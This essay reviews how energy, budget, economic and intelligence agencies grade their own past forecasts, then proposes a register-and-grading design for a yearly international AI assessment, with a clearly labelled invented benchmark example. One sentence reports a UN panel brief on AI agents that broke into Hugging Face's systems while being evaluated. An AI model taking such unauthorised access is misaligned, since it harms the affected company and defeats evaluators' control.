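Several public bodies routinely grade their own forecasts, and some have done so for decades. Their records may help show whether publishing past errors makes later ones smaller, which is harder to determine than whether old projections were right.

### How the energy tables work

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) is the statistical agency of the Department of Energy. Its Annual Energy Outlook projects American energy production, use and prices decades ahead. The EIA also occasionally publishes a retrospective that compares old projections with what happened.

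EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022) has a grid for each quantity, with a row for every edition and a column for every calendar year. Each row shows how accurate one edition was over time, and each column shows whether successive editions became more accurate about one year. In the grid for oil prices, the 2000 edition's projection for 2008 was 72% too low, and the 2009 edition's projection for 2020 was 276% too high.

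A summary table reduces each grid to two figures, the average size of the error and the share of projections that were too high:

| Quantity | Average error, ignoring direction | Share of projections too high |
|---|---|---|
| Total energy use | 9.2% | 81.3% |
| Price of gas for power stations | 46.9% | 57.8% |
| Coal-fired electricity | 48.8% | 97.8% |
| Gas-fired electricity | 19.8% | 8.1% |
| Solar electricity | 46.2% | 19.9% |
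| Wind electricity | 29.4% | 16.2% |
| Net petroleum imports | 487.5% | 73.5% |

The second figure is more useful for learning. Projections of gas prices and coal-fired electricity have almost the same average error, but nearly all the coal errors are in the same direction, which gives an analyst a consistent bias to correct. The figure also reveals an error in the retrospective's text. The EIA writes that its projections for gas-fired electricity were "higher than actuals" by about 19.8%, but they were too high only 8.1% of the time, so it must have meant lower.

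Some of the figures are easy to misread. The percentage error for petroleum imports is enormous because net imports fell to nearly zero and then below it, so even a small miss is a large percentage of the actual value. The EIA also reports the standard deviation of its errors at each distance ahead, which measures how much the errors differ from one another, not how large they are. For solar, it falls from 14.2% in an edition's first year to 6.0% ten years later, but this doesn't show that the projections improved with distance. If every ten-year projection were about 80% too low, the standard deviation would be close to zero.

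### Did later editions do better?

The summary table doesn't show whether routine review improved the forecasts, because it pools all the editions. Comparing it with an older table doesn't show this either. In EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective Review*, an earlier report in the series, the average error for petroleum consumption was no more than 2.9%. It was 10.5% in 2022, but by then the EIA was also grading projections made much further ahead.

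A fair comparison keeps the distance the same. The 2022 grid for economic growth makes this possible, since it gives the error in average yearly growth over each edition's first five years. Grouping the editions gives:

| Editions | Average error in yearly growth | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1994–2000 | 1.1 percentage points | All seven too low |
| 2001–2008 | 1.1 percentage points | Seven of eight too high |
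| 2009–2018 | 0.5 percentage points | All ten too high |

The errors in the EIA's growth projections halved after 2008, but that is poor evidence that reviewing them helped. The middle group includes the financial crisis, which made growth unusually hard to forecast, and the five-year periods overlap heavily. The EIA also buys these projections from an outside company, which may be responsible for any improvement.

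The change in the direction of the errors matters more. The 1990s editions were all too pessimistic about growth, but every edition from 2003 to 2018 was too optimistic. An editor who raised the 2003 growth forecast to compensate for the earlier pessimism would have made that forecast less accurate.

Forecasts of energy demand have a similar history. *Understanding Errors in EIA Projections of Energy Demand*, from the research group Resources for the Future, describes a study of 22 years of forecasts that found "a fairly persistent tendency to underestimate" demand, by an average of 2% a year over one to five years ahead. In the 2022 retrospective, which covers later years and longer forecast horizons, four out of five projections of total energy use were too high.

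*Asymmetry and Interdependence when Evaluating U.S. Energy Information Administration Forecasts* (Garratt, Petrella and Zhang, 2022) found the same instability in the EIA's quarterly forecasts of the world oil market from 1983 to 2019. Its price forecasts had no significant bias on average, but they were too high until the late 1990s, too low in the decade before the 2008 crisis, and too high again after 2010. Its demand and supply forecasts were too low by an average of 1% or less.

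These biases may be partly defensible. A forecaster who minds one kind of miss more than another will sensibly lean away from it, and with suitable weights on each kind of miss, the EIA's forecasts look rational. However, the weights were inferred from the forecast errors, and that method can excuse a great many biases. The EIA's forecasts beat a simple rule that assumes no change when both were judged by ordinary squared error, although they did noticeably worse on prices. With the weights that excuse the bias, they were no longer significantly better than the rule.

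The EIA's projections for coal, wind and solar have each tended to err in the same direction year after year. In response, the agency published a study of its wind and solar projections in 2016 and has significantly revised its model's inputs since 2015. But it didn't add electricity from each source to the retrospective, its main review of past projections, until 2022, so for years that review left out some of its best-known errors.

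EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) reports that coal again declined faster than projected, and that wind and solar grew faster than projected. It shifts from percentage errors to charts of trends and includes a data file covering most scenarios since 2005. Researchers can do more with the file than with the old tables, but other readers have lost the two columns that showed the size and direction of an error at a glance.

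### When the agency replies that it wasn't forecasting

The EIA has an answer to much of this criticism. Its main scenario assumes that laws stay as they are and temporary policies end on schedule. Congress extended the tax credits for wind and solar several times, so the scenario was bound to project too little of both. New laws also tend to reduce the energy used per dollar of output, which the EIA overestimated 96% of the time.

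Through the 2010s, the main scenario in the World Energy Outlook, published by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, repeatedly showed yearly solar installations levelling off, but they kept climbing. The 2010 edition projected that world solar capacity would reach about 180 gigawatts in 2024, a level it actually reached around the start of 2015. The IEA similarly replies that its scenarios follow from stated policies and aren't forecasts.

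The reply is partly fair. Legislators need to know what current law would do, and they can't learn that from a projection that guesses what they will do next. But as Garratt and colleagues point out, people use these scenarios as forecasts anyway. Changes in the law also explain only some of the errors. The EIA itself attributes much of its error on gas to drilling techniques that improved faster than it had assumed. In some years, gas production exceeded even the EIA's scenario for unusually plentiful supply.

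The IEA also publishes five-year outlooks for renewable energy that it does call forecasts. In December 2022 it raised its forecast for capacity growth by almost 30% from the year before, which was then its largest upward revision. Governments had adopted new policies after Russia invaded Ukraine, so the earlier forecast wasn't necessarily careless. But the IEA later judged it too low, and the error can't be explained by saying the outlook wasn't meant as a forecast.

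EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) renames its main scenario from the "Reference case" to the "Counterfactual Baseline" and warns readers not to regard it as the most likely of the eleven scenarios. This should prevent some misunderstandings, but it also leaves someone planning a power station without a central forecast, and a later grader without an EIA forecast to compare with what happened.

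### Budgets and economic growth

The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of legislation for Congress, has the same problem with current law but handles it differently. Its economic forecast includes changes already written into law, such as a limit on one tax deduction that falls from $40,000 to $10,000 after 2029 (CBO, 2025). But before grading its budget projections, it removes the estimated effects of laws that Congress passed later (CBO, 2026).

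Adjusting for the cost of new laws tests the analysts more fairly than the EIA's raw comparison does, but the CBO estimates those costs itself. If it overestimates the cost of a law, the adjustment will hide some of its forecasting error. Publishing the error with and without the adjustment would let readers see how much difference it makes.

The opinion article *Congress Should Be Skeptical About CBO Projections* (RealClearMarkets, 2026) cites the CBO's own assessment for 1983 to 2024, which found an average yearly error of 6% for total revenue and 18% for corporate tax. It also claims that the CBO repeatedly underestimates revenue, but an average error of 6% doesn't show whether the estimates were too high or too low. The article equates 6% with about $400 billion a year, which would require revenue of nearly $6.7 trillion. Federal revenue in 2025 was about $5.2 trillion, so the right figure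 is closer to $310 billion.

CBO (2025) compares its economic forecasts with others, including those from the White House and two surveys of private economists, using records that go back as far as 1976. This comparison accounts for how hard the period was to forecast, because everyone faced the same recessions. But these forecasters use the same data and read each other's work, so one of them can be as accurate as the rest while making all the same mistakes.

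The International Monetary Fund's (IMF's) growth forecasts show why a simpler benchmark is worth adding. *An Evaluation of World Economic Outlook Growth Forecasts, 2004–17* (Celasun, Lee and colleagues, 2021) found that short-term forecasts in the IMF's main economic report had little bias and were about as accurate as those of Consensus Economics, a firm that averages private forecasts. The IMF's forecasts for two to five years ahead tended to be too high, and in up to half of countries they were less accurate than assuming that growth would match its recent average.

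The IMF's forecasts had been reviewed before. In an evaluation for the IMF fifteen years earlier, Allan Timmermann, one of the study's authors, had already reported that they tended to overpredict growth. Freedman (2014), in *An Evaluation of Commissioned Studies Assessing the Accuracy of IMF Forecasts*, judged the statistical quality of such studies to be very good, so measurement was probably not the problem. Schwartz, the director of the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, wrote in the *Foreword* to a 2014 report by the office that procedures for learning from past forecasts existed but that staff didn't always use them fully.

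Schwartz also reported that short-term forecasts for countries borrowing from the IMF were unbiased in most cases, but tended to be optimistic in high-profile cases with exceptionally large loans. This may be because a gloomy forecast makes a very large loan harder to justify. If so, a better error table won't help much, because the forecasters may already know that their forecasts are too optimistic.

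Subtracting the average error from every forecast wouldn't work well either. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *The Quality of IMF Forecasts* finds that the median error in current-year growth forecasts from 1990 to 2012 was typically much closer to zero than the mean. A few very bad misses therefore account for much of the average error, so the correction would make many good forecasts worse and still leave the worst ones far off.

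### Correcting the forecast with a formula

A formula works better when the error is the same for nearly everyone. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) studied 15 Canadian government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts attached numerical probabilities to their forecasts in internal drafts, then removed the numbers from the finished reports. Outside experts later determined the outcomes.

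Of 3,881 judgements in the reports, 2,315 were unconditional forecasts, and 1,514 of those had a number, a clear outcome and complete data. The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of these cases. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.074, compared with 0.240 for always forecasting the overall frequency of events. About a fifth of the numerical forecasts were too vague to grade cleanly. When Mandel and Barnes included those with partial marks, the score rose only to 0.090.

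The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, meaning that their probabilities were too close to 50%. It was worse on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers, perhaps because the analysts expected to be blamed for a confident mistake. Mandel and Barnes corrected for it by pushing every probability away from the middle:

new probability = p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

When a is 1, the probabilities don't change. Of the values tested from 1 to 3, 2.2 worked best. That value turns 60% into 71% and 75% into 92%, and leaves 50% alone. The typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2.

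The overall improvement is much smaller than threefold. The Brier score falls only from 0.074 to about 0.060, because poor calibration accounted for only about a fifth of it. Mandel and Barnes also chose the value of 2.2 using the same forecasts on which they measured the gain, which overstates it. They warn against overfitting and advise other agencies to study their own forecasts before copying the correction. Readers who have learned that a source is underconfident may also be adjusting for it already, and would then be correcting forecasts that had already been corrected.

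A version that keeps to the analysts' usual scale has a worse problem because it turns 90% into 100% and 10% into 0%. This barely affects average calibration, but if analysts warned that an event had a one-in-ten chance, a minister would be told it was impossible.

*Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a larger follow-up by the same authors, examined 2,013 forecasts expressed in words such as "likely" and again found good calibration with some underconfidence. The bias therefore seems reasonably stable, as a correction requires. A proper test of the correction would be to apply the original formula, without refitting it, to new forecasts.

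### Adjusting for pessimism about democracy

Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, regularly asks experts how likely various bad events are, such as deadly violence over an election result. Little's *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events* graded 69 of these forecasts and found that the experts overestimated the risk. They gave the events an average probability of 45%, but 22% happened.

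Taking the median of the experts' answers helped, and so did a statistical adjustment based on how often events at each probability had occurred:

| Forecast | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Individual experts, unadjusted | 0.20 |
| Median of experts, unadjusted | 0.17 |
| Individual experts, adjusted | 0.14 |
| Median of experts, adjusted | 0.10 |

Little's baseline is a forecast of 50% on every question. A forecast of 22% on every question would have scored 0.17, the same as the unadjusted median, although nobody knew the 22% figure in advance. The adjusted median therefore beats this tougher baseline only because of the adjustment.

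Most of the error came from events with a median forecast from 50% to 75%. The overall total implies that only about one of these 13 events happened, compared with one of the 40 below 50% and 13 of the 16 above 75%. The adjustment therefore lowered the experts' probability that the Senate would remove its parliamentarian by June 2025 from 50% to 14%, and the Senate kept her.

This one success is weak evidence, and the score of 0.10 probably overstates the accuracy of the adjusted forecasts. Little doesn't describe testing the adjustment on events that weren't used to make it, and many of the 69 outcomes depended on the same few people and elections. The adjustment may correct for pessimism about democracy in particular, or for a tendency to overestimate the chance of any dramatic event a survey asks about. The experts forecast too few neutral or good events to tell which.

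Bright Line Watch now uses the adjustment routinely. Its *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), a survey of 568 experts, publishes the adjusted medians beside the raw ones and compares them with forecasts from Metaculus and three AI systems. Metaculus forecasters gave a 45% probability that officials will direct law enforcement not to enforce a court order in 2027–2028, while the adjusted experts and the AI systems gave between 11% and 24%. According to Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), one AI system made its forecasts in June, while the Metaculus figures are from August. Some of the disagreement may reflect news that came out between those dates.

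For some questions, the group had no earlier forecasts of the same type on which to base an adjustment. For example, the experts gave a 27% chance that, if a losing candidate refused to concede, the winner would not be sworn in on time. The group suspects that this is too high as well, but cannot work out by how much.

The more serious risk is that the adjustment stays the same when the world changes. By August 2026, 11 of the 37 events on a related list for 2025–2026 had happened. The questions are different, so this can't be compared directly with the earlier 22%. But if bad events have become more common, a correction based on quieter years will lower forecasts that were rightly high. The EIA's growth forecasts erred in both directions within a decade, and political scientists' errors may not be any more consistent.

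### Forecasters who got better

None of these corrections required anyone to forecast better. The best evidence that people can improve comes from the Good Judgment Project. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led it during a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) use this kind of work to answer people who doubt that anyone can usefully put a probability on a unique event.

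The organisers assigned volunteers at random to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams. The training took less than an hour and taught people, among other things, to start from how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates. Over four years, it improved Brier scores by 6–11% compared with no training, enough to lower a score of 0.20 to about 0.18. Teams were about 23% more accurate than individuals in the first year. Forecasters were overconfident by about three percentage points overall, and training and teamwork together reduced this to one.

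Forecasters were randomly assigned to the training, so the difference can't be due to keener people signing up for it. The project's most famous result is that the top 2% of forecasters did even better after the organisers put them together in elite teams. This evidence is weaker because the organisers didn't randomly assign equally good forecasters to stay outside the teams, so it is hard to separate the effect of the teams from the talent and effort of their members.

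The effect of feedback is harder to judge. The experiment tested training and teamwork, but forecasters in every group could see their scores as questions resolved, so there was no group without feedback for comparison. The Canadian analysts did very well without systematic scores, although they had to defend every judgement to a manager.

Other comparisons of forecasters by experience have the same gap. Senior Canadian analysts were better than junior ones at separating events that happened from events that didn't, and experts who had answered ten or more Bright Line Watch surveys were more accurate than those who had answered one or two. The senior analysts and repeat respondents may have learned from practice, or weaker analysts may have left and less careful experts may have stopped answering.

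The agencies' records can't show whether routine review improves forecasts because, like the graded AI forecasts, they have no comparison group. A before-and-after comparison could still help if an agency changed one method on a known date and then graded forecasts of the same quantities made equally far ahead, but a calm decade could produce the same improvement. It is easier to test a formula by fitting it to old forecasts, applying it unchanged to the next ones, and checking whether they improve. An improvement would justify using the formula but wouldn't show that any forecaster had learned.

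Showing that routine review itself improves forecasts would require random assignment. An agency with many forecasting teams could give a randomly chosen half their graded records before they start the next edition, and the other half theirs only after they finish. The result would be very noisy with only a handful of teams, and the teams would have to avoid discussing their records with each other.

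## A design for a periodic AI assessment that can find its own errors

Routine review should let the readers and authors of an AI assessment find out which claims failed and give them a decent chance of working out why. The case for including it rests on that modest benefit, because nobody has shown that it makes forecasters more accurate. Authors have to do much of the work when they write the assessment, a year before it is graded, because graders can only use what was written down at the time.

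The design below suits a yearly report with a chair, a few dozen writers and a small permanent staff, roughly the scale of the *International AI Safety Report*. Some of the design's numbers, such as how many forecasts to make, are judgement calls.

### Rhythm, core questions and the number of forecasts

Published proposals for international AI assessments mostly include an annual report. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggested that four working groups each publish a half-yearly report and then an update, which a committee of experts would combine into the annual report. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) preferred two separate series. Independent scientists would control a yearly report on advanced AI, and governments would help write a broader UN report over several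 years. The UN chose a yearly report and says its panel can also update the General Assembly up to twice a year.

A year also suits forecasts, because it is long enough for things to change and short enough that most of the people who made them will still be available to explain their reasoning.

Shorter updates are better for covering events. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first brief less than twelve weeks after its preliminary report. The brief concerns AI agents that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was evaluating the agents. The panel explains in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that the brief separates what the incident shows from what might happen with more capable agents. Every update should make this separation and list the earlier claims that the event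 bears on. An update shouldn't overwrite a forecast. If the authors change their minds in June, they should add the new probability as a separate dated entry, and graders should score both.

Half of the forecast questions should stay the same, word for word, for at least five annual editions. This stable core works best with quantities that will outlast any particular test, such as the money lost to AI-enabled fraud or the share of new models whose safeguards outside testers break within ten attempts. The other half can change to cover recent developments. When a core question has to be replaced, the authors should answer both the old and new versions in one edition.

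The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) describes a cheap way to collect the data for these questions, in which governments do most of the collecting and the UN collates their reports, as the World Health Organization does for epidemic risks. But a count of AI incidents will go up whenever another country starts reporting. A second count, covering only the countries that reported in both of the years being compared, would remove that effect.

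Each edition could reasonably include 24 forecasts, three on each of eight subjects. If outcomes have a correlation of 0.1 within a subject and none between subjects, 24 forecasts carry about as much information as 20 independent ones, so three editions provide the equivalent of about 60. The standard error of the average gap between probabilities and outcomes is then about √(0.2/60), or 5.8 percentage points, taking 0.2 as a typical value of p(1 − p), where p is the forecast probability. With that error, the assessment would detect a 16-point bias towards expecting too much or too little progress about four times in five. Smaller biases will take longer to detect, and repeating the core questions somewhat reduces the effective number of independent forecasts.

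### Before publication

The staff register every sentence in the finished summary that has a number, a date or a statement about the future. If this yields fewer than 24 forecasts, the authors add some. A program then draws ten more sentences at random from the rest of the text. This prevents authors from leaving a claim off the list because it looks risky.

Whoever runs the assessment also has to decide in advance what counts as one claim. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports that the inventor Ray Kurzweil counted 108 predictions in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil*, outside assessors graded 172 from the same book. One assessor marked a prediction about intelligent roads false and the next remark, that local roads would still be mostly conventional, true. Counting the two as a single prediction would change the success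 rate.

Most of the ten random sentences will be findings about the present. Someone who didn't write them should compare each one with its original source before the edition goes to press. This check would have caught the errors about the glacier date and eight-hour engineering tasks if the draw had included them.

For each forecast, each author separately writes down a probability before the group discusses it, and the staff record the median and range. The authors then agree on a resolution rule. To test it, an editor invents a few outcomes, including at least one awkward one, and asks two people outside the project to grade them. If the two disagree, the rule needs rewriting.

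The authors should record the assumptions behind each forecast as values where they can. A later grader can rerun a forecast that assumes "training compute grows fivefold a year", but not one that assumes "investment remains strong". The baseline forecast needs the same precision, because "the trend continues" can give two answers. If the best score on a test rose from 41% to 62% last year, another 21-point rise gives 83%, but an equal rise in log-odds gives 79%.

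All this goes into a claim register, which readers can download. The template below has a sample entry about PatchTest, an imaginary test in which AI models try to fix 100 security flaws in real software.

| Field | What to record | Invented entry, January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Edition, claim and core question | 2027-14, core question 5 |
| Printed wording | The sentence in the summary | "AI will probably be able to fix most serious software flaws by the end of 2027" |
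| Kind | Finding, forecast, conditional projection or scenario | Forecast |
| Gradeable form | Event and deadline | A public model fixes at least 80 of PatchTest's 100 flaws by 31 December 2027 |
| Probability | Median and range of the authors' answers | 70% (40–85%) |
| Resolution rule | Who decides, from what data | The score that the test's maintainers publish, with one attempt per flaw |
| Void if | Conditions that cancel the forecast | The maintainers publish no scores after June 2027 |
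| Baseline | Rule, result and probability | Last year's rise in log-odds repeats, giving 79 flaws; 50% |
| Assumptions | Values a grader can replace | Log-odds rise by 0.85, as in 2026 |
| Dissent | Probability and reason | 40%: one unusual model produced most of last year's rise |
| Verdicts | Each grader's verdict and reason | Blank until due |
| Score and diagnosis | Brier score, baseline's score, source of any error | Blank until due |
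| Later versions | Links to reworded or replacement claims | Blank |

The assessment includes both the printed wording and the gradeable form because they will often differ. A reader can then object that fixing 80 flaws on a test isn't the same as fixing "most serious software flaws", and it is better to have that argument before the result is known.

The roboticist Brooks (2019) has kept a simpler register. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions running to 2050 and planned to review them every year. For the first review he left the original post unchanged, typos included, and copied its tables with a new column for updates, so anyone can compare the two versions.

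### Recording dissent

Large groups usually deal with disagreement by softening the text. Members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) affirm broad agreement with the preliminary report but don't have to endorse every point, so readers can't tell which points some members doubted. Morse and colleagues suggested a norm of including every credible position and letting member states add dissenting footnotes.

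Dissent is more useful as a probability than as a paragraph because a later grader can score it alongside the original estimate. Someone who thinks 70% is too high can enter 40% with a sentence of explanation. If the same dissenter is closer to the truth for several years, the authors should find out what that person knows.

Morse and colleagues would also let governments change the wording of the annual report by a two-thirds vote. That power shouldn't extend to the register. A government could add its own forecast to an entry, but if it could alter the authors' number, a later grader would be scoring a negotiated figure rather than the authors' forecast.

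### Between editions

One staff member keeps a dated, sourced log of events that might resolve a claim, break an assumption or show that a finding was wrong. Most entries take a few minutes. Some should trigger a review, and the assessment's authors should choose those triggers in advance. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop, suggests that whole institutions do a similar job, collecting incident reports and usage data and turning them into "triggers for review or revision".

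Useful triggers for a yearly assessment include a developer announcing that it will retire a model the staff need for comparisons, or the best score on a core test passing 85%. Once scores are that high, the test may be useful for less than another year, so the staff should start looking for a replacement.

The staff enter corrections in the register immediately and leave the old wording visible. They mark a disputed claim as contested on the day the complaint arrives, whereas the IPCC waits until the dispute ends. They also publish the complaints they reject.

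Keeping a living document beside a fixed one has precedent in this field. Ziosi and colleagues keep an online repository alongside their paper on open problems in risk management.

### Who grades

Kurzweil judged 102 (94%) of his 108 predictions for 2009 entirely or essentially correct. Armstrong's nine volunteers rated 42% of the predictions true or weakly true, and a second group rated only 30% that way. Both groups found slightly more than 10% impossible to decide.

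This is the best evidence for using outside graders, but it covers only one man's predictions, and the graders also disagreed with each other. Commenters on Armstrong's post pointed out that volunteers might not know about recent technology and might read vague predictions less charitably than the person who made them. The blogger Luu graded a different list of Kurzweil's predictions and put their accuracy at 7%, compared with a claimed 86%. Outside graders have their own biases, but they don't have the author's stake in the result, and clear resolution rules leave them less to argue about.

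Three graders per claim should be enough. Each works alone, chooses true, false, void or "cannot decide", and gives a one-line reason. They then read one another's reasons and can change their verdicts, but the original verdicts stay in the register. *Kurzweil's predictions' individual scores* has a good format for publishing disagreement. It lists the average verdict, the spread and the share of "cannot decide" answers beside each prediction.

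An edition with 40 registered claims and three graders per claim needs 120 assessments, or 60 hours of work at half an hour each. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* describes a much larger exercise, Armstrong's follow-up, in which 34 volunteers made 3,078 assessments of 105 statements, or about 29 per statement.

The graders go down the numbered list and can't skip anything that is due. Neither the chair nor the writers should choose the graders. Pouget and colleagues compared possible hosts for an independent report and rated the International Science Council, which brings together scientific bodies from many countries, strong on independence and global inclusion but uncertain on competence. That is a drawback in an organisation that has to write about advanced AI, but it matters less for appointing three graders. The *International AI Safety Report* and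 the UN panel could also grade each other, if they didn't share a chair.

Some claims depend on company data that graders can't see. Pouget and colleagues proposed trusted intermediaries that would receive such data and remove sensitive details before any of it became public. For grading, an intermediary might need to answer only one question, such as whether a model had passed a stated threshold by a stated date.

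### From verdicts to the next edition

After grading, the authors look for the source of each miss before they make any new forecasts. They first check whether the starting figure was right. Then they replace the assumed values with the actual ones and rerun the forecast. If it now comes out right, the assumption was at fault, and if it doesn't, they look at the reasoning. Finally, they check whether the question measured what the printed sentence was about, which they should also do for the hits.

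Some evidence suggests that people who do this forecast better. Luu found that the more accurate forecasters tended to have learned from past errors, while the poor ones rarely examined theirs and instead advertised a few lucky hits. But he picked the accurate forecasters from memory, which he acknowledges could bias the comparison, and good forecasters may simply be more likely to check their errors.

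Any change to the test, sample or wording needs a bridging comparison, and the results go into the change log. Each entry gives the date, what changed, the reason, and the size and direction of the effect on old figures. METR's log entry for its curve-fitting mistake left out the size and direction of the effect.

The log should also record changes to definitions. *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces official definitions of AI from 2019 to 2026 and argues that successive rewordings obscured the role of human designers and developers. The panel may have had good reasons for its wording. A log entry with the earlier definition, the new one and the reason for the change would have let readers judge those reasons without reconstructing the history.

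The change log and the graded register should come before the new findings. Otherwise, readers will compare the new score with the one they remember and only later learn that the test was different.

### One claim through three editions

The PatchTest forecast came due at the end of 2027. (Everything in this example is invented.) In November the maintainers published a score of 83 for the best model, above the threshold of 80. Then a researcher found that fixes for 30 of the flaws had been on a public website for months, so the model might have seen them in training. The model had fixed all 30 of these flaws, but only 53 of the other 70, or 76%.

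Two graders marked the forecast true because the resolution rule named the published score. The third chose "cannot decide". The January 2028 edition therefore lists the claim as true but contested and gives all three graders' reasons. The forecast's Brier score is 0.09 if the claim is true and 0.49 if it is false, while the baseline scores 0.25 either way, so a reader who agrees with the third grader can see how much the verdict affects the score.

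The authors conclude that they chose the question badly because they hadn't considered published fixes. From now on, they count only the 70 flaws without published fixes. In the change log, they restate the best score for 2026 from 62 out of 100 to 40 out of 70, so that nobody compares the old total with the new one. They now forecast a 55% chance that a model will fix at least 63 of the 70 by the end of 2028, again assuming that log-odds will rise by 0.85.

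A model fixes 67, and all three graders agree that the forecast came true. By now, though, five models score between 64 and 67, and the test barely separates them. The maintainers have released a harder version with 100 new flaws, so the staff run the best model from each year on both:

| Best model of | Old test, out of 70 | New test, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 40 | 10 |
| 2027 | 53 | 21 |
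| 2028 | 67 | 58 |

On the old test, progress looks steady, with 13 more fixes in 2027 and 14 more in 2028. On the new test, the gains are 11 and then 37. In log-odds, those gains are 0.87 and 1.65, so the pace nearly doubled. Converting the old scores to log-odds also suggests an acceleration, but with one flaw more or less in 2028, the estimated rise could be anywhere from 1.7 to 2.4.

The forecast was right even though it wrongly assumed a rise of 0.85. The authors would have kept that assumption if they had examined only their misses. The January 2029 change log opens with a warning that the 2027 model's score falls from 76% to 21% on the new test, although the model is the same. The baseline for the end of 2029 is 88 flaws if the faster pace continues and 77 if the old one returns. Forecasters' habit of choosing a number in between has worked badly, so an author who wants to write 82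 should have to explain why.

### What each practice rests on

The costs below are rough estimates for an edition with 40 registered claims.

| Practice | Evidence | Strength | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable core of questions | Panel surveys and repeated tests, where fixed questions made changes visible | Good | Some dull questions by year three |
| Selecting claims by rule | Kurzweil's 108 predictions and his assessors' 172 | Weak; a single case | One day |
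| Probabilities and resolution rules | Thousands of scored forecasts in intelligence work and tournaments | Strong | About an hour per forecast |
| Trial grading of rules | None | Argument alone | Half an hour per forecast |
| Recorded assumptions | Reruns of 17 old climate projections | Strong for climate, weaker for AI | A few minutes per forecast |
| Baselines | Individual tournament forecasters who failed to beat simple rules | Good | A few minutes per forecast |
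| Dissent as a probability | None | Argument alone | A few minutes per dissent |
| Event log with triggers | None | Argument alone | Half a day a week |
| Outside graders | Armstrong's assessments of Kurzweil | Moderate; one man's predictions | 60 hours |
| Diagnosis by source of error | Climate reruns and Luu's comparison of forecasters | Good for explaining errors, weak for reducing them | Two or three days |
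| Bridging comparisons | METR's results on old and new tasks | Strong | High, and impossible once a model is gone |
| Change log before findings | METR's and Anthropic's logs help readers, but nobody has tested the position | Argument alone for the position | One afternoon |

### A version for a small team

Two or three people can't run all this, but they can get much of the benefit from about a week's work a year. They should make ten forecasts, each with a probability, a deadline, a resolution rule, a baseline and one line of assumptions. Five should answer questions they expect to ask again. The register can be a public spreadsheet, as long as they also post a dated copy somewhere they can't edit it.

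Two small teams can grade each other's ten forecasts, which takes an afternoon and costs nothing. The next edition then opens with a page containing the verdicts, the diagnosis of each miss and any changes of method. If a team relies on another organisation's test, it can usually use that organisation's bridging comparison.

At ten forecasts a year, it will take a long time to learn much about calibration. But the page of diagnosed misses is useful from the second edition, because assessors can identify a wrong starting figure or an ambiguous rule from a single case.

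### Objections

Authors who know they will be graded may make only safe claims. The economist Bryan Caplan, one of the forecasters on Luu's list, has a 100% record, mostly because he made very conservative predictions and took the other side of bad bets. Scoring against a baseline removes most of the reward for safe claims, and the selection rule keeps the summary's bold sentences on the list of claims to grade.

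The assessment's authors can still write a vaguer summary. A sentence such as "risks may evolve" contains no number or date, and an adviser who wants to avoid trouble will suggest more sentences like it. Each edition could publish its count of gradeable claims, and outside readers could nominate five vague sentences for the authors to make precise. Readers could then see if the summary was getting vaguer, but this wouldn't prevent it, so the objection partly stands.

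Governments may refuse to accept probabilities. Pouget and colleagues warn that political interests can dilute a report that policymakers help to draft, especially where it assigns likelihoods to future scenarios. They note that critics have accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of compromise. Yet numbers themselves don't seem to be the problem. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) observes that the IPCC's reports often favour outcomes with numerical estimates because its members can agree on them. Agreement is harder to reach on extreme risks, where AI experts disagree most.

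Whether an assessment can publish probabilities depends largely on who has the final say over its text. Bengio and colleagues included outside forecasts with probabilities in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, even though more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers to it. The advisers gave only technical feedback, and the report doesn't represent their governments' views. The UN panel also has full discretion over its content, so it could publish probabilities in May 2027 if its members wanted to. The objection holds for any document that governments approve line by line, but such a document can cite an independent register without adopting its numbers.

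A register that no government had any part in might be accurate but have no influence. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) argues that scientific panels lose authority when political legitimacy and scientific credibility fall out of balance. Letting governments propose some of the core questions, while the scientists answer them, would give officials a reason to look up the results.

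AI mostly changes too fast for an assessment to keep asking the same questions about test results. METR needed new tasks twice in 2026, and a benchmark that is hard in January may be useless by December. Questions about losses, incidents, revenue or the number of people using AI last much longer, because someone can still count these after every current test is obsolete. Their meaning can still drift, since "using AI" may soon describe anyone who owns a phone. A core of twelve questions might lose two or three a year, which is tolerable if the old and new versions overlap for one edition. If a sudden leap in capabilities made half the core obsolete, that would itself be worth reporting.

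The last objection is that opponents will use published errors to discredit the whole report, and they probably will. A single wrong date about glaciers in an IPCC report led to a scandal and an outside review, and an AI assessment that lists its own failures makes them easier for critics to find.

The authors can at least tell readers beforehand how many misses to expect. If they make 24 forecasts with an average confidence of 70%, about seven should fail even if their calibration is perfect. If the edition prints this number, a headline a year later saying "the experts were wrong seven times" will do less damage. The number will also give readers good reason to be suspicious if no forecast fails.

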